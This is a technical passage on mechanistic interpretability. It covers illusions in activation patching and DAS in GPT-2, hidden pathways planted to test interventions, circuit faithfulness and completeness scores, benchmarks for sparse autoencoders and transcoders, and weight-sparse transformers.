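Makelov and colleagues built a three-unit network that does this. It copies its input x to h₁ and h₃, leaves h₂ at zero, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the signal to the output. The table shows two ways of patching activations from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1.

| State | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
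| Input 1, patched along h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along h₁ and h₂ equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches produce the output for the other input, so the output alone can't show which direction the network uses.

The same effect appears in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". According to earlier work on this circuit, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that record to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task.

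Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries the position of the names. DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, makes the model answer as if the names had been in the other order. The table shows how much different patches reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one in the model's output scores. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

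| What they patched | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches give consistent results. In the MLP block, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that is disconnected from the block's output, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected in this way. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

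The same mechanism may explain why researchers can change a language model's factual answer by editing the weights of one MLP layer, even when other evidence suggests that the layer doesn't store the fact. Makelov and colleagues found that such an edit is roughly equivalent to intervening along one direction, which can work by activating a dormant pathway.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

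Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a good direction can also fail the test. In the three-unit network, h₃ is the direction everyone accepts, but it has a disconnected part, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues removed that part and repeated the patch from 5 into 1, the output was only 1.8. They argue that real inputs will usually produce some variation that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation can include it.

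The toy network can't settle the matter. By the same calculation, the illusory direction gives 2.6, so it looks better than h₃. Rescaling what remains of each vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their experiments, gives 5 for both. The test can't distinguish the two directions because a network with one output reads only one direction. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP block writes to 768 dimensions.

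Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch along the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A preference can fall by half without changing any answer, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, and that three components with an effect this large would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts.

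The reply is convincing about the toy network and factual recall, but it doesn't fully explain why patching the whole MLP activation has no such effect. The MLP may hold two subspaces that both carry the names' positions and normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues accept that their results allow this, but think it unlikely because a suitable direction exists even when the MLP's weights are random. Either way, an intervention that changes the output doesn't by itself identify what the model normally uses.

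This problem is less serious for attribution graphs than for DAS. Nobody optimises a dictionary feature to change a particular answer. Cross-layer transcoder features also write to the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend as a safer place to intervene. But the interventions on the Dallas graph set features to negative multiples of their usual activations, and changes that large could activate pathways the model doesn't normally use.

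### Planted pathways

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) calls a pathway hidden if it is inactive on natural activations but influences behaviour under an intervention. Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to find out how often interventions succeed through them. They set each planted unit's threshold just above the highest value it reached on any test prompt, so the units stayed inactive until an intervention pushed the model beyond its usual range. They then switched the units off to identify which successful interventions depended on them.

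In one task, the model had to choose between "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". With the easily detectable kinds of pathway in place, 81–100% of DAS's successes got most of their effect from the planted units. On subject-verb agreement, where the model's own signal was stronger, that share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B. Gradient descent therefore often selects a hidden pathway, but not always. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly all successes to under 5%.

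On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did worse than guessing at detecting false successes, because the false successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen got better results by repeating each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it shows on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measuring how much of the decision disappeared. This worked well for pathways that pushed single neurons out of range, but was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

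In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity. The main exception was DAS on subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. When barred from the direction it would normally find, DAS seemed to depend on such activity in about 30% of its successes. The low figures are reassuring only about pathways that involve out-of-range neurons. On planted pathways, the same check caught 80–94% of the false successes that involved such neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved unusual combinations. The check also covered only MLP neurons at the last token.

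Researchers could apply this check to the Dallas swap by recording each neuron's range on prompts to which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Sacramento". They would then repeat the swap with later neurons held within those ranges and see whether the model still answers "Sacramento".

### Faithfulness and completeness

Interventions on single features leave open whether a circuit contains everything that matters. Kevin Wang and others (2022), who mapped the indirect object circuit in GPT-2, asked that a circuit be faithful, complete and minimal. A faithful circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself. A complete one contains all the important paths, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) measures by removing the circuit and seeing what the rest of the model can still do. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use these scores:

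faithfulness = probability of the answer with only the circuit / probability in the intact model

completeness = probability of the answer without the circuit / probability in the intact model

The ideal values are 1 and 0, so a lower completeness score is better. Attribution graphs have a different completeness score, based on error nodes.

A backup path can make a circuit look good on one score and bad on the other. Suppose a main path gives the right answer a lead of 3 over the wrong one, and a backup path adds ReLU(2 − main), so the backup contributes nothing while the main path is working.

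| Paths left in the model | Main | Backup | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Main only | 3 | – | 3 |
| Backup only | – | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | – | – | 0 |

If we measure the lead instead of the probability, a circuit containing only the main path has a perfect faithfulness of 3/3 = 1. Its completeness is 2/3 because removing the main path activates the backup. Adding the backup to the circuit lowers completeness to 0. A search that removes one path at a time wouldn't find the backup, since removing it from the intact model changes nothing.

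An attribution graph of this prompt would also omit the backup path, because it is inactive. That would be a correct account of how the model reached its answer, despite the poor completeness score. If both paths were active all along and either was enough, the same score would mean that the circuit had left out part of what produced the answer. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by recording the second path's activity in the intact model. GPT-2 has backup heads for the indirect object task, so this concern applies to real models.

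Faithfulness can also go above 1. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that 79 attention heads kept about 60% of a model's margin in favour of the right answer, while a larger set of 189 heads did better alone than the intact model, because the omitted heads had on balance been reducing the margin. An explanation that leaves out such heads can score very well on the task and still misdescribe what the model does.

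### Dictionaries compared with known features

Researchers can also apply these tests to a whole dictionary if they know which concepts a task requires. Makelov and colleagues (2024) returned to the indirect object task and labelled each prompt with the repeated name, the other name and the order of the two. They built a supervised dictionary for GPT-2's activations from these labels and used it as a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained without labels.

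One experiment first replaced activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and checked whether the model could still do the task. It then removed the reconstructions, keeping only the average activation and the reconstruction error. If the model can still do the task from these, the dictionary has missed information the task depends on, however much variance it explains. The same check would be useful for the error nodes in attribution graphs.

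Another test measured how many dictionary features had to be changed to make the model behave as if a name or the order of the names were different. It searched for the best features to change and ignored their labels, so a dictionary that divided the task in an unfamiliar way could still do well. In the 2024 version, SAEs trained on the task's own sentences needed fewer changes than SAEs trained on general text, and both did worse than the supervised dictionary. The later version of the work found newer SAE designs competitive, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. The benchmark also requires people to choose the right concepts, which is feasible for a sentence about two names but much harder for ordinary text.

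Artificial data avoids that difficulty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate activations from a large set of known features that are correlated, hierarchical and in superposition. SAEs trained on this data had several of the faults seen in SAEs trained on language models, including good reconstruction from poor features. An SAE that used a more powerful search procedure, matching pursuit, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the noise from superposition, without learning the true features. This supports the early worry of Bricken and colleagues that a stronger encoder might find things the model can't use. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to test the benchmarks. It includes SAEs with random or shuffled weights and a perfect dictionary made of the true features, so a benchmark is faulty if it doesn't rank the perfect dictionary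 above the damaged SAEs.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can also train a language model from the start to have circuits that are easy to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They began with a dense model, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, and usually reduced the number gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero.

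The models were trained to predict Python code, and Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that achieved a given loss when every other unit was held at its average activation. At equal pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model. Removing the circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance, so the circuits did well on completeness as well as faithfulness.

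The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One MLP neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. These components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a researcher could plausibly understand them without choosing a task first. That isn't possible with CLT features, which have millions of virtual weights to other features.

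Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, which is good evidence for the circuit because the team predicted the failure on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may count brackets in a similar way, though other methods could also fail on long lists.

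The 16-fold difference probably exaggerates how tangled dense models are. Gao and colleagues count individual components of the residual stream as units, and there is little reason to expect a dense model's features to align with those components. When Arora and colleagues counted neurons instead of components of an MLP block's output, their circuits shrank about 100-fold. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of units.

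Even in the sparse models, concepts in harder tasks were spread over several nodes that also did other things. To simplify the bracket circuit, the team removed a later layer that seemed only to amplify an earlier signal, then rescaled that signal to compensate. They warn that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition, so they checked this case by replacing the later layer's signal with a multiple of the earlier one. This did less than a fifth as much damage as deleting it. They also acknowledge that holding unused units at their average values is a weaker test than giving them values from random text, which was much harder for their circuits to pass.

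*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. A weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so its role in one task may not fully explain it. Still, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect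 the method to produce models that compete with the best dense ones.

### A known answer for transcoders

*Sparse Transformer* takes an approach that needs less compute, limiting the number of active neurons and leaving the weights dense. Its main model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute at each token. On a test of how well short descriptions predict when neurons activate, the model scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model with the same loss. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping only eleven neurons preserves 95% of that probability, and removing those eleven reduces it to a fifth.

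Because the model's neurons are known and mostly readable, they can serve as ground truth. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained an SAE and a transcoder on one MLP block, giving each as many features as the block has neurons and the correct number of active features. They then compared the features' output vectors with those of the neurons. The average cosine similarity between a neuron and its closest feature was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder also did better with other sparsity levels and designs.

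This supports using transcoders in attribution graphs, but 0.71 is not close to full recovery, because a vector with that similarity has only about half its squared length along the true direction. The transcoder still reconstructed the block's output with an error of 1%, so a transcoder can reconstruct outputs accurately with noticeably wrong features, even under nearly ideal conditions. The comparison covers only one layer. A fuller test would train a CLT on the whole model and check whether its graph for the "eat" prompt contains the eleven known neurons in the right order.

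The team also compressed the sparse block into an ordinary one with 1,024 neurons. Each new neuron took on parts of about 150 original ones, and one combined body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. So superposition can arise in neurons when a small block has to imitate a larger one trained on real text. But this small block had to reproduce features learned by a network eight times as wide. An ordinary model learns its own features and may learn ones that fit its neurons better, as Cammarata argues.

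### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse models directly with dense ones by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model. They added "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP block. They trained for accurate translations and for predictions that stayed close to the dense model's when a run started in one model and finished in the other.

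They then changed a single channel in the sparse model that recorded whether a string had opened with a single or a double quotation mark, and used the bridge to translate the change for the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel that tracked whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

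These results show that the dense model responds to a concept found in the sparse one, but not that it computes the concept by the same steps. The bridge could in principle act through a pathway that the dense model doesn't normally use. A more demanding test would be to change each intermediate step of the sparse circuit in turn and check whether the dense model's later activations change to match. Both models had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

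Evidence also suggests that making a model sparse changes how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trained existing models to make their attention sparser while preserving their performance. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40–50%. The paper treats this as expected, since its aim is to reorganise the computation into simpler pathways. A readable sparse version is therefore a source of hypotheses about how the original GPT-2 works, and each hypothesis still needs testing in the original model.
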